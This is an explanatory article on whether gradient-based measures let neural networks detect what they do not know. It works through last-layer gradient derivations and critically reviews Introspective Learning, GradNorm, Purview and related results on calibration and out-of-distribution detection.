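# Introspective learning and gradient-based uncertainty: can a neural network know what it does not know?

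## What a network could know about its own competence, and what a gradient measures

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's individual answers. The field exists because nearly all neural networks answer every input, including those they cannot handle, and their wrong answers look much like their right ones. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes will also label a photograph of a teapot as one of the three. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the field's aim as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use cannot.

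Some proposals use gradients, which engineers also use to train networks, to detect when a network doesn't know something. A gradient measures how a network's weights would have to change to fit a given answer. These proposals reason that if the change would be large, the network probably hasn't learned the matter. Some describe this in terms of self-knowledge. *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022), for example, defines introspection as the measured change in a network's weights when someone supplies another label for the input. Whether such a measurement counts as introspection depends partly on the arithmetic and partly on what one means by knowing.

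### From an image to a gradient

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a layer computes for a given input is the hidden state at that layer. The weights are the adjustable numbers in these computations, and training consists of adjusting them. The last layer turns the final hidden state, written h, into one score z for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

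p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. If the score for "cat" is 2.9 higher than the scores for "dog" and "fox", the softmax gives about 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A language model does this at every step of its answer, with each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary as a class.

Training needs examples with known labels. For each example, a loss function measures how bad the prediction was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 3 if it was 0.05. The gradient of the loss contains one derivative for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many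 examples.

Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, give the usual argument for using gradient size to measure uncertainty. Once training has settled, the average gradient over the training distribution is close to zero. A good network should therefore have small gradients on inputs like those in its training data, and inputs far from them may produce large ones. This is plausible, but the average can also be near zero because large individual gradients cancel. Suppose half the photographs of some animal are labeled "dog" and half "fox", and the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. Every photograph still produces a large gradient, with the two labels pushing the weights in opposite directions, and further training on similar data won't make these gradients smaller.

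### Four ways of not knowing

That animal is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and which more data would not remove. Blurred photographs and questions with several acceptable answers both produce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs slightly, and taking more readings doesn't make any one of them less noisy.

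Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, and more data could remove it. A network trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, but another hundred cat photographs would largely fix the problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) adopts a Bayesian definition for language models. Many settings of the weights are plausible given the training data, and the epistemic uncertainty about an answer is the variance of its predicted probability across those settings.

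A novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input is of a kind the training data did not cover; other inputs are in-distribution. The distinction is fuzzy. A teapot is OOD for the cat-dog-fox network, but by Valdenegro-Toro's definition so is a cat of a breed missing from the training set, and the network may well classify that cat correctly. Novelty also doesn't guarantee high epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. If every plausible boundary between cats and dogs puts a bizarre input far over on the dog side, the epistemic uncertainty about it is low. People often assume that a network must be unsure about whatever its training left out, and Grünefeld and colleagues decline to use OOD detection as a test of their epistemic estimate because it relies on that assumption.

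A knowledge gap is a question the model cannot answer correctly, whether or not it is confident. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting such gaps as a different task from uncertainty quantification, because a model can be highly confident and still wrong.

A network can have a knowledge gap even when its input is familiar and its uncertainty is low. Suppose the people who labelled the training photographs filed every Shiba Inu, a reddish dog with pointed ears, under "fox". Given a new photograph of a Shiba Inu, the network wrongly assigns "fox" a probability of 0.97. The input is familiar because the training set held hundreds like it. Epistemic uncertainty is low because weights that fit the data will give the same answer, and more photographs from the same labellers would only reinforce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is also low because the labelling mistakes are consistent.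 Scattered mistakes would raise it by giving similar pictures different labels. A signal that tracks novelty or uncertainty, however accurately, will not flag this error. Language models can end up in the same position when their training text repeats a popular misconception more often than the correction.

### Measuring how good a warning signal is

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated network makes predictions with about 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. If fewer are correct, the network is overconfident, which Valdenegro-Toro considers worse than underconfidence because it gives users a false sense of security. He reproduces a 2025 example in which researchers showed the model Claude increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto. Claude's answers changed from the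 name of the bridge to Kyoto and then to Lake Como in Italy, but its stated confidence never fell below 60%.

Calibration alone is a weak test. A network that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the errors. The AUROC measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, where the tester chooses what counts as positive, such as a wrong answer or an OOD input. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and scored each picture by entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. A random item of clothing outscored a random digit 97 times in 100, an AUROC of 0.97. Some of the clothing still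 had very low uncertainty, and some malformed digits had high uncertainty.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. At an FPR95 of 50%, the detector accepts half of the OOD inputs even though it already rejects 5% of the in-distribution ones. A detector can have an FPR95 around 50% and still have a respectable AUROC.

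A figure's meaning depends on which cases count as positive. The 0.97 for clothing against digits measures how well a detector recognises novel inputs, and a detector could match it while missing every mislabelled Shiba Inu.

### Three senses of "the network knows"

A signal that identifies a network's errors well could support any of three claims about the network, which differ a lot in strength.

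The weakest claim is that an outsider can read the signal from the network. This doesn't require the network to know anything, just as a mechanic can tell from an engine's knock that it is about to fail. By default, gradient scores support only this claim, because the gradient plays no part in producing the answer. The network computes its output probabilities in a forward pass, and a gradient exists only if someone then chooses a label, computes a loss and runs a backward pass. However, some of the quantities used to compute the gradient are already present during the forward pass, and later layers could in principle use them.

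Training a component to predict the network's errors can support a stronger claim. Often this component is a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the network's internal quantities. Wang and colleagues train a probe on features computed from gradients and hidden states, using questions already marked as answerable or unanswerable for the model. If a probe succeeds on new questions, the features carry information about correctness. But the probe may have learned only that, for example, questions about obscure people usually go wrong, which a separate program could learn from the questions alone. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information about a model's own state that nobody could recover from the input alone. A successful probe doesn't establish privileged access without further controls.

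The strongest claim is that the network represents that it lacks the answer, and that this representation causes it to decline, hedge or look the answer up. Saying "I don't know" is not sufficient evidence, because a model may have learned to produce the phrase after certain kinds of question, whether or not it could have answered them. An experimenter can get stronger evidence by finding the internal state that supposedly represents ignorance, altering it, and checking whether the model begins to answer questions it used to decline. A network might pass the weaker tests but fail this one if it contains a readable signal of its own errors that nothing downstream uses.

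### The missing label

A loss compares a prediction with a label, so computing its gradient requires a label. The dataset supplies one during training, but at test time the label is unknown because it is what the network is being used to predict. Computing a loss gradient then requires a stand-in label, and designers have chosen very different ones.

*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deals with active learning, where the task is to choose which unlabelled examples are worth paying a person to label. Its method is meant to select examples whose true label would cause a large update to the network. Because the true label is unknown, the method uses the class the network predicts. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) applies the same method to malware detectors. *Gradients as a Measure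 of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) instead uses a "confounding label", deliberately unlike the single-class labels of ordinary training. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a detector of OOD images that uses a uniform label, which gives every class the same probability.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, propose trying each class as the label in turn and averaging the gradient sizes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. This takes little compute with three classes but becomes infeasible when the answer has many parts, because the number of possible labels grows exponentially with the number of pixels or time steps. *Deep Active Learning with Noise Stability* (2022) raises this objection to methods that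 average over assumed labels. Ten pixels with three classes each allow 59,049 labellings, and a twenty-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^100.

Work on language models has used other methods. Wang and colleagues treat the model's own generated answer as the label. If the model has not answered yet, they take the gradient of the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which needs no label. Grünefeld and colleagues also avoid using a loss. They differentiate the predicted probability itself, though someone still has to choose which answer's probability to use.

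These choices are not interchangeable, and researchers have sometimes confused them. Igoe and colleagues point out that Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients on unfamiliar inputs while Huang and colleagues expected them on familiar ones, even though both groups, as Igoe and colleagues read them, measured the gradient against a uniform label. For a network's last layer, a short derivation shows how the gradient's size depends on the prediction and the label.

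### The gradient at the last layer

Write W for the weights of the last layer, a matrix with one row per class and one column per entry of the hidden state h. The scores are z = Wh, plus a constant for each class that makes no difference here. Write the stand-in label as a list t of shares that add up to 1. The list (1, 0, 0) names the first class, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the uniform label. The cross-entropy loss is then

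L = −Σ_k t_k log p_k = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k t_k z_k

where the second form follows from the definition of the softmax. Differentiate with respect to one score, z_i. The first term gives exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i again, and the second gives t_i, so

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

The weight W_ij multiplies h_j on its way into score i, so by the chain rule its derivative is (p_i − t_i)h_j. For the whole matrix,

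∂L/∂W = (p − t)hᵀ

Ash and colleagues derive this with the predicted class as the label, and Huang and colleagues derive it with the uniform label. A common way to reduce the matrix to a single score is to take its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because each entry is the product of one entry of p − t and one entry of h, this norm equals the L1 norm of p − t times the L1 norm of h.

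In this example, h = (2, 1), whose L1 norm is 3, and the network makes a confident prediction, p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), for cat, dog and fox. With the predicted class, cat, as the label, p − t is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The absolute values add up to 0.2, so the gradient norm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With the uniform label, the differences are about 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283, so the norm is 1.133 × 3 = 3.4. For the same h and an unsure prediction, p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the norm is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 with the predicted class and 0.133 × 3 = 0.4 with the uniform label. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the averaging rule of Igoe and colleagues to the same numbers.

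| Stand-in label | Confident prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Unsure prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Uniform | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Each class in turn, weighted by its predicted probability | 1.11 | 3.96 |

A large gradient indicates doubt under one label and confidence under another, so the claim that large gradients indicate ignorance has a definite meaning only when the label is specified. Apart from the factor for h, the norm measures the distance between the prediction and the label. A confident prediction is close to a label that names its own top class and far from one spread evenly over all classes. Huang and colleagues observed both trends in the same image classifier.

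Given the label, the last-layer gradient depends only on the predicted probabilities and the hidden state h. With the predicted class as label, the L1 norm of p − t is 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest predicted probability, so the gradient norm adds only the size of h to ordinary confidence. A confident prediction whose hidden state is six times as large gets a norm of 3.6, the same as the unsure one above. Whether the size of h helps indicate familiarity is an empirical question. The norm also can't distinguish the sources of doubt. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 may come from a blurred photograph or from too little training data, and with equal hidden states the two cases get the same norm.

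The score works even less well for the Shiba Inu. Ash and colleagues prove that, among labels that name a single class, the predicted class always gives the smallest gradient. (Their proof uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, but the result also holds for the L1 norm.) This suits their purpose, because it makes the score a conservative estimate of the update that the true label would cause. But it is a serious weakness for finding knowledge gaps, because the gap between the two gradients is largest when the network is confident and wrong. If the right answer to the confident example is "dog", the gradient with the true label has a norm of 2 × 0.95 × 3 = 5.7, more than nine times the 0.6 that the stand-in label gives.

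Gradients at earlier layers are harder to summarise. For any weight w in the network, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = Σ_i (p_i − t_i) ∂z_i/∂w

The stand-in label therefore still controls how the terms combine, and the whole gradient still vanishes if the prediction equals the label. But the sensitivities ∂z_i/∂w depend on the rest of the network and could carry information that is absent from p and h. Wang and colleagues study gradients of this kind in intermediate layers, where each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the hidden states of all the tokens in the text, with weights from the backward pass. Any information that gradients provide beyond the network's own confidence has to come from those sensitivities or from the size of the hidden state.

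## Introspective Learning: asking an image classifier why it did not choose another class

John Locke held that ideas come from sensation, which takes in information through the senses, and from reflection, in which the mind observes its own operations. Prabhushankar and AlRegib, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, apply this division to image classifiers. They describe an ordinary classifier as having only the sensing stage, in which it matches patterns in an image to patterns from its training and outputs a class. Introspective Learning adds a reflection stage. This stage computes gradients for the classes that the classifier did not choose and passes them to a second network, which makes the final decision.

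Their main example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. After the classifier outputs "spoonbill", the reflection stage poses a question for each class, such as "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" Heat maps illustrate the answers, highlighting the bird's neck for "flamingo" and its body for "crane". The authors supplied the verbal explanations that a flamingo would have an S-shaped neck and a crane would have white feathers. The method itself produces only the highlighted regions. The second network's input is a list of numbers taken from gradients at the classifier's last layer, not the heat maps.

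### From N questions to one backward pass

Prabhushankar and AlRegib define introspection as the measured change in a network's weights when it is given another label, so each question becomes a calculation. For the spoonbill photograph, the method computes the loss with "flamingo" as a stand-in label and takes its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, without updating them. Repeating this for every class, including the predicted one, gives N gradients for N classes.

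Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of the classifiers is a version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, whose final hidden state has 64 entries. Its last layer has 640 weights, so the ten gradients, one per class, contain 6,400 numbers and take ten backward passes to compute. A lemma reduces the amount of storage needed, and a theorem reduces the number of backward passes.

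According to the lemma, the gradient for a supplied label in a well-trained network has only two non-negligible rows, those of the supplied class and the predicted class. Keeping only the supplied class's row from each gradient is therefore enough, and this reduces the 6,400 numbers to 640. The last-layer formula gives the same pattern. Row k of the gradient is (p_k − t_k)h, so when the prediction is confident, the supplied class's row is close to −h, the predicted class's row is close to h, and the rest are close to zero. Prabhushankar and AlRegib show this for an image of a handwritten 5, where the gradient for the label "0" has one visibly negative row and one visibly positive row. The pattern is fainter on CIFAR-10, where the network makes less confident predictions.

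The paper's proof is less sound than its result. It replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2, which is accurate only for scores near zero, while also assuming that the predicted class's score is large. Suppose that score is 10 and nine other classes score 0. The exact row for the predicted class is 0.9996h, but the proof's expression gives about 0.083h. The lemma also describes the gradients as pairwise orthogonal (at right angles to each other), but whole gradients are not, because they all share the predicted class's row. In the earlier example of a confident "cat" prediction, the gradients for "dog" and "fox" are about 65 degrees apart. Only the rows for the supplied classes are orthogonal, because they belong to different weights, and this is enough for the storage saving.

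The theorem replaces the N backward passes with one, using a label that has a 1 for every class. For cross-entropy this is exact at the last layer and needs no approximation. Each class's gradient is (p − t)hᵀ, where t has a single 1, so adding up all N of them gives

(Np − 1)hᵀ

where 1 stands for a list of ones. The all-ones label gives the same matrix in one pass, because its entries add up to N and the softmax term in the loss therefore counts N times. With p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and h = (2, 1), the multipliers are (1.7, −0.85, −0.85) and the L1 norm is 10.2. This is three times the 3.4 that the uniform label gave, and in general the all-ones gradient is N times the uniform-label gradient that Huang and colleagues use in GradNorm.

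Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same hidden state h, so the answers to "why not flamingo?" and "why not crane?" differ only in the number that multiplies h, which depends only on the predicted probabilities. If the hidden state has lost some detail of the bird's neck, the gradient can't recover it.

### The loss the experiments use

The proofs assume cross-entropy, but for the main experiments Prabhushankar and AlRegib chose squared error. They compare the raw scores z with an all-ones label multiplied by M, the average top score over the training images, so that the supplied label is as confident as the network's own predictions. Averaged over the N classes, the squared error has the last-layer gradient

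(2/N)(z − M)hᵀ

where M is subtracted from every score. The theorem's equation no longer holds here, since the sum of N separate gradients would contain Nz where this contains z. The shortcut works anyway. The row for class k is exactly the row that someone would get by supplying class k alone, so one backward pass delivers the 640 numbers that the lemma says to keep.

These features are products of scores and hidden-state entries, minus M times the hidden state. The classifier has computed the scores and the hidden state by the end of the forward pass, so a few multiplications would produce the features without a backward pass.

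The authors flatten the matrix into a list and scale its values to between −1 and 1. If they scale each image's list separately, this discards the overall size of the gradient, which most gradient-based measures of doubt rely on. They then feed the list into a three-layer network with about 223,000 weights and train it to output the correct class, using the same training images as the classifier and keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

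### Results on clean and corrupted photographs

According to the abstract, robustness rises by 4% and calibration error falls by 42% on noisy data. The test set is CIFAR-10C, made by applying 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five strengths each, for a total of 950,000 images. None of the distortions appear in training. Calibration error here means expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by sorting the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

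| Classifier | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, with second network | ECE on CIFAR-10C, alone | ECE on CIFAR-10C, with second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.02% | 90.93% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.01% | 92.92% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.09% | 93.17% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-101 | 93.11% | 93.03% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

On clean photographs, the second network changes almost nothing, and average ECE is 0.04 with or without it. On distorted photographs, it raises accuracy from 67.89% to 71.4% for ResNet-18 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for ResNet-50. The "4%" gain is therefore about three and a half percentage points, rounded up. The rounded calibration errors in the table imply a reduction closer to 48% than 42%.

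The accuracy gains grow with the strength of the distortion and vary by type. They exceed five points for seven of the 19 distortions and are among the largest for blurs. Accuracy improves little under changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to their use of the last layer, since earlier layers have already filtered out such low-level information. Calibration still improves for brightness and saturation.

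The method also helps with some shifts that don't involve added noise. When a ResNet-18 is trained on photographs of office objects from a high-quality camera and tested on webcam pictures, the method raises accuracy from 78% to 90.7%. On a harder test, with synthetic images for training and real ones for testing, it raises overall accuracy from 38.1% to 43.6% but lowers accuracy on five of the 12 classes, including buses, where accuracy falls from 38.1% to 19.6%.

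Introspective Learning doesn't explain these results well. It argues that for a familiar image, the gradients for all classes except the predicted one tend to zero, so the second network learns nothing new, whereas for an unfamiliar image those gradients become informative. The last-layer formula implies the reverse. In the confident "cat" example, the gradient norm is 0.6 for the label "cat" and 5.7 for "dog". The same holds for squared error, because a familiar image's top score is close to M and the row for that class nearly vanishes. A simpler explanation for the clean result is that the hidden state already separates the classes so well on clean photographs that most classifiers trained on it would agree.

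Their argument for better calibration has a different problem. It assumes the second network's output equals the expected true label given the first network's output. A network with that property is calibrated by definition, so the argument can't show that training will produce one, especially for distortions that weren't in the training data.

### Is it the gradient or the second network?

Adding a newly trained network to a classifier might change its accuracy anyway, so the important question is whether the gradients contribute anything. Prabhushankar and AlRegib ran a fairly good set of comparisons to test this, all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10C. They compared various classifiers trained on the 64-entry hidden state with classifiers trained on the 640 gradient features.

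| Input | Classifier on top | Accuracy on CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Original last layer | 67.89% |
| Hidden state | Retrained last layer | 67.86% |
| Hidden state | Four layers, 6,200 weights | 66.85% |
| Hidden state | Three wide layers | 64.78% |
| Hidden state | Vote of the 10 nearest training images | 66.31% |
| Gradient features | One layer, 6,400 weights | 71.0% |
| Gradient features | Three layers | 71.4% |
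| Gradient features | Vote of the 10 nearest training images | 68.76% |

The gradient features matter, and extra weights do not explain the gain. Adding layers on the hidden state makes the results worse, while a single layer on the gradient features gets nearly the full improvement. The gradient features also come out 2.45 points ahead with the nearest-neighbour method, which trains no second network.

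The comparisons don't show that the features matter because they are gradients. The class scores are a linear function of the hidden state h, so each feature is a quadratic expression in the entries of h, and a single layer trained on these features can produce curved boundaries between classes where the original last layer produces flat ones. Other quadratic expansions of the hidden state might do just as well, and so might the scaling step, which the paper describes only for the gradient features. An experimenter could easily test both possibilities by scaling the hidden state in the same way and by multiplying it by 10 random combinations of its entries instead of the 10 class scores. If those controls matched 71%, "reflecting on other classes" would be a loose description of a useful feature expansion. Without them, it's hard to say how much the class scores contribute.

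Results with different losses give some evidence that the form of the features matters. All nine losses tested on CIFAR-10C beat the plain classifier. Cross-entropy, the loss used in the proofs, had the lowest accuracy at 69.47%, and squared error with the scaled label had the highest at 71.4%. A likely reason is that a confident softmax gives all the unchosen classes probabilities near zero, which flattens the differences between them, while the raw scores keep those differences. The best loss was chosen on the same benchmark that supplies the headline result, which slightly overstates the method's benefit, but even the worst loss gains about 1.6 points over the plain classifier.

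In one of the paper's experiments, the second network does explain most of the improvement. SimCLR trains a network without labels by having it match altered copies of the same image. A SimCLR version of ResNet-18 scored 70.28% on CIFAR-10C, and 73.32% with introspection. The authors recognised that this comparison was unfair and added an ordinary labelled classifier on top of SimCLR, with no gradients involved. This scored 72.79%, so about five sixths of the apparent gain came from training a classifier with labels.

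The gain also shrinks when the first network is already robust. Adding distorted images to the training data raised plain ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.89% to 76.86%, and introspection added another 1.12 points. AugMix, a method that trains on chains of image alterations, reached 89.85% with a different network, and introspection raised this to 89.89%. Someone who wants accuracy on distorted photographs should start with the training data. The calibration benefit shrank less, and introspection still reduced ECE by 43% when added to AugMix.

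The calibration results lack a comparison with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number fitted on held-out data to make the network less confident. Introspective Learning states that temperature scaling was left out of the classifier's training, and doesn't report it as an alternative to the second network. It might not match the second network, since both setups have the same ECE on clean images and a temperature fitted on those might do little for distorted ones. But it takes almost no computation, and the 42% reduction is relative to a network with no calibration step, which is easy to improve on.

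### Active learning, unfamiliar images and picture quality

Prabhushankar and AlRegib then used the second network in other tasks. For active learning, they took five standard rules for choosing which images to label, including Ash and colleagues' gradient-based method, and applied each to the second network's outputs instead of the classifier's. Averaged over 20 rounds, ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points on images with Gaussian noise (from 25.0% to 26.5% with Ash and colleagues' method) and by at most 0.3 points on clean images. Better selection of training images should help on clean images too, so the gains seem to reflect the same robustness to noise more than better selection.

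For OOD detection, they used a DenseNet, another kind of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, and computed two existing scores from each network. The first is the highest softmax probability. The second, ODIN, adjusts the input and softens the probabilities before taking the highest. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better.

| OOD images | Highest probability: classifier → second network | ODIN: classifier → second network |
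|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.7% → 19.7% | 52.3% → 9.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.4% → 51.3% | 66.8% → 48.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 58.0% → 54.4% | 42.2% → 51.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 28.0% → 27.5% | 6.6% → 23.7% |

The improvement on textures is large, and more impressive because the second network never saw an OOD image in training. On ordinary scenes, which look more like CIFAR-10 photographs, the second network adds little to the simple score and makes ODIN much worse. Introspective Learning also tests detection under an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to mislead a network. The classifier's AUROCs ranged from 0.25 to 0.57 and the second network's from 0.73 to 0.99. This comparison is hard to interpret if the attack targeted only the classifier, because such an attack would probably do less damage to a different network.

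The most direct test of uncertainty gave the weakest results. On 160,000 rotated CIFAR-10 images, the introspective ResNet-18 did worse than an ensemble and three Bayesian methods on both measures of how good its probabilities were. Its Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, was 0.89, while the others scored between 0.71 and 0.85 (lower is better). Prabhushankar and AlRegib call its performance comparable to that of the Bayesian methods, which is more favorable than the scores justify. It did beat TENT, the only other method in the comparison that they class as needing a single pass through one network.

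Introspective Learning uses image quality assessment to connect its method with human introspection, on the grounds that people must reflect to rate how distorted a picture looks. The experiment replaced the features of an existing quality estimator, UNIQUE, with gradients. The correlation with people's scores rose from 0.872 to 0.908 on one set of human ratings and from 0.869 to 0.877 on another. Of six significance tests against plain UNIQUE, covering three kinds of correlation on each set, only the one for the gain from 0.872 to 0.908 passed. The setup compares an image with its own reconstruction and takes gradients from the first layer. It has no classes, alternative labels or trained second network, so it provides little evidence about the classifier method. Rating a picture is also not a clear case of human introspection.

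### Which sense of knowing the method reaches

The gradient features contain information that an outsider can read and use, which is the weakest of the three senses of "the network knows". The second network comes close to the intermediate sense, a trained component that predicts the network's errors, but Prabhushankar and AlRegib train it to name the class, without telling it which of the classifier's answers were wrong. Its confidence tracks accuracy better on distorted images. This is useful, but a model with a better last layer would have the same property.

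The second network changes the final answer, so the combined system does act on the signal. One could argue that this meets the strongest sense of knowing what it does not know. However, the system always outputs one of the ten classes and cannot decline to answer, and no experiment identifies a state in either network that represents an input as beyond its ability. The classifier itself is unaffected by the second network.

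The method also can't detect errors that come from the labels. In the earlier example where every Shiba Inu in the training set was labeled "fox", the second network would learn from the same labels and confirm the mistake. The paper acknowledges a similar limitation, that the second network can only strengthen any bias in the first, and recommends human intervention between the two stages in sensitive applications.

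They also acknowledge that the size of the feature list is a limit, because it grows with the number of classes. For 1,000 classes and a hidden state of 2,048 entries, the list would have about two million numbers per image.

### The group's work before and after

*Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) introduced the all-ones label before the theorem, as one of its confounding labels, and justified it differently. Suppose a network trained on dogs and horses is given an image labeled "car". Lee and AlRegib reasoned that training on a familiar image would only have to link existing features to the new label, while training on an unfamiliar one would also have to build new features, so its gradient should be larger. They computed the squared size of the gradient for each set of weights throughout the network, so their method has access to the earlier-layer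 sensitivities that Introspective Learning leaves out. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the highest softmax probability.

Lee and AlRegib reached that figure by training a small detector on gradient sizes from both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same dataset as the test images. This was a large advantage, because a detector in real use wouldn't have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) expanded the approach under the name Purview and kept this kind of training. Purview had the best AUROC in 17 of 24 OOD comparisons. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, it did worse than the highest softmax probability (0.858 against 0.877 with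 a ResNet), even though its detector had trained on CIFAR-100 images.

Purview also tests whether the contrast with other classes matters. Lee and colleagues repeated the house-number detection with different stand-in labels. The AUROC was 0.9990 with the all-ones label, 0.9984 with the network's own predicted class, and 0.9985 when they backpropagated the top score with no label. So for very unfamiliar images, a trained detector does about as well without any contrast with the classes the network didn't choose. The all-ones label had a clearer lead on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, at 0.749 against 0.710 for the predicted class.

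In slides for a December 2023 tutorial, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) cite the Introspective Learning paper as the theory behind Purview's all-ones label. The paper's theorem matches Purview only loosely, because it concerns cross-entropy at the last layer, while Purview measures gradients at every layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

By 2024 the group was using more modest language. *VOICE* (2024), which deals with uncertainty in heat-map explanations, lists neurobiological, behavioural and reasoning-based theories of why gradients are useful, then interprets them as the uncertainty of a loss function. In *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) adopt the same interpretation and address a more practical problem, finding a classifier's wrong answers among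 ordinary images. To compute their new score, GradTrust, they supply a label that marks ten likely alternatives to the prediction, then measure how unevenly the resulting last-layer gradient is spread across classes.

GradTrust was tested on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using 14 pretrained networks. The images were ranked by each score, and the score was graded by the area under the curve of accuracy against rank, with 100 as the best value. For ResNet-18, GradTrust got 91.8, the highest softmax probability 79.0, and Purview's all-ones gradient score 64.9. Purview ranked below the softmax probability on all 14 networks. The margin between the two highest class scores, which needs no gradient, beat GradTrust on five networks, most of them newer transformer designs. The comparison did not include Introspective Learning.

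The group was still teaching methods for analysing trained networks in February 2025, when Prabhushankar, AlRegib and Wang (2025) presented *Inferential Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial on vision and language models. In November 2025, Prabhushankar and AlRegib's public code contained only the programs for the heat maps. The entry for the introspective features, on which all the accuracy and calibration results depend, was still marked "Coming soon", so outsiders who want to check the 2022 results have had to start from the paper's text.

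## Gradient size as a detector of unfamiliar images

Introspective Learning passes last-layer gradients to a second network, which then chooses the class. GradNorm, from a year earlier, uses no second network. It measures the gradient's size and treats an image as unfamiliar if that size is small. Huang and colleagues designed it to work on an already trained classifier, with no further training and no examples of unfamiliar images.

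### How GradNorm works

The method starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With C classes, the divergence between the uniform distribution u and the prediction p is

D(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C

The first term is the cross-entropy loss with a uniform label, and the second is a constant, so the gradient is the same as the uniform-label gradient. In the worked example on stand-in labels, that gradient scored 3.4 for a confident prediction and 0.4 for an unsure one. Huang and colleagues compute it for the last layer's weights only and take the L1 norm. The detector relies on networks being more confident about familiar images than unfamiliar ones.

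For the main test, Huang and colleagues took a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet and showed it four kinds of OOD images: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from the SUN and Places collections, and close-ups of textures. They compared GradNorm with four existing scores. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's hidden states lie from the average for each class, allowing for the spread of the training data. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

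| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |

On average, GradNorm beats the energy score, the best of the older methods, by 16 points, but it still accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images. It also did better on a second network, DenseNet-121, with 41.00 against 51.29 (lower is better).

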